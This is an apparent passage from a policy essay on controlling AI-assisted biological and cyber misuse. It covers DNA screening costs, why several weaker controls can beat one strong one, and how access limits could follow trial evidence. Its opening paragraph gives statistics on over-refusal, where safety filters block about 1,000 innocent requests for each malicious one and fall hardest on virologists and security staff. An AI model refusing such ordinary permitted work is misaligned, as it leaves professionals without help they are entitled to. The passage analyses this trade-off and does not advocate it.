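Refusals don't affect most people, but they inconvenience a few professions. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of innocent ones will block about 1,000 innocent requests for every malicious one. Most of these will come from people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security staff. Developers can reduce this burden by verifying professionals and giving them fuller access, but this requires collecting personal information, and developers will occasionally trust the wrong person.

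DNA screening has the same problem on a smaller scale, but a supplier can resolve a false alarm by asking the customer a few questions. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that screening must already be fairly cheap, since so many companies do it voluntarily, and that a universal requirement would spread the expense more evenly. Voluntary screening is good evidence that large suppliers can afford it, but small ones may find it harder.

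### Choosing controls when the constraint is unknown

In the staged model, a control that halves an actor's chance of success at any one stage also halves the overall chance of success. Three such controls at different stages reduce the overall chance to an eighth of its original value. Defenders therefore do not have to find the actor's weakest stage, although that is where help would benefit the actor most.

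The difficulty is that some controls will turn out to have no effect, because the actor already has plenty of what they restrict. Suppose that compute, expertise and materials are equally likely to be what an actor lacks, and that only the control aimed at the right one will work. A government could spend its whole budget on one control that would cut the risk by 80 percent if it had guessed correctly. On average, the remaining risk would be:

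(0.2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73

If the effort were split among three weaker controls, each able to halve the risk, exactly one would work and the remaining risk would be 0.5. The numbers are invented, but spreading the effort leaves less risk than concentrating it whenever the weaker controls remain effective enough.

If an actor can get the same expertise from either an AI model or a trained accomplice, blocking only one of them may achieve very little. Access controls and scientist programmes therefore work better together than alone. Materials controls are less vulnerable to substitution, because plutonium is harder to replace than a teacher.

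For biological misuse, a reasonable set of controls would begin with universal DNA screening and vetting, which are cheap and would remain useful even if AI made everyone an expert. Inspections would hinder organised groups. Thresholds would identify which AI models need testing, the test results would determine how far to restrict access, and developers would take particular care before publishing weights. Cyberattacks require no materials that could be controlled, so preventing them has to depend more on restricting model access and repairing software quickly.

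The balance should also change with the evidence. If a trial found that newer models made beginners five times as likely to succeed, blocking all access to those models would remove 80 percent of beginners' chance of success instead of 29 percent, and much stricter limits on access would be easier to justify.
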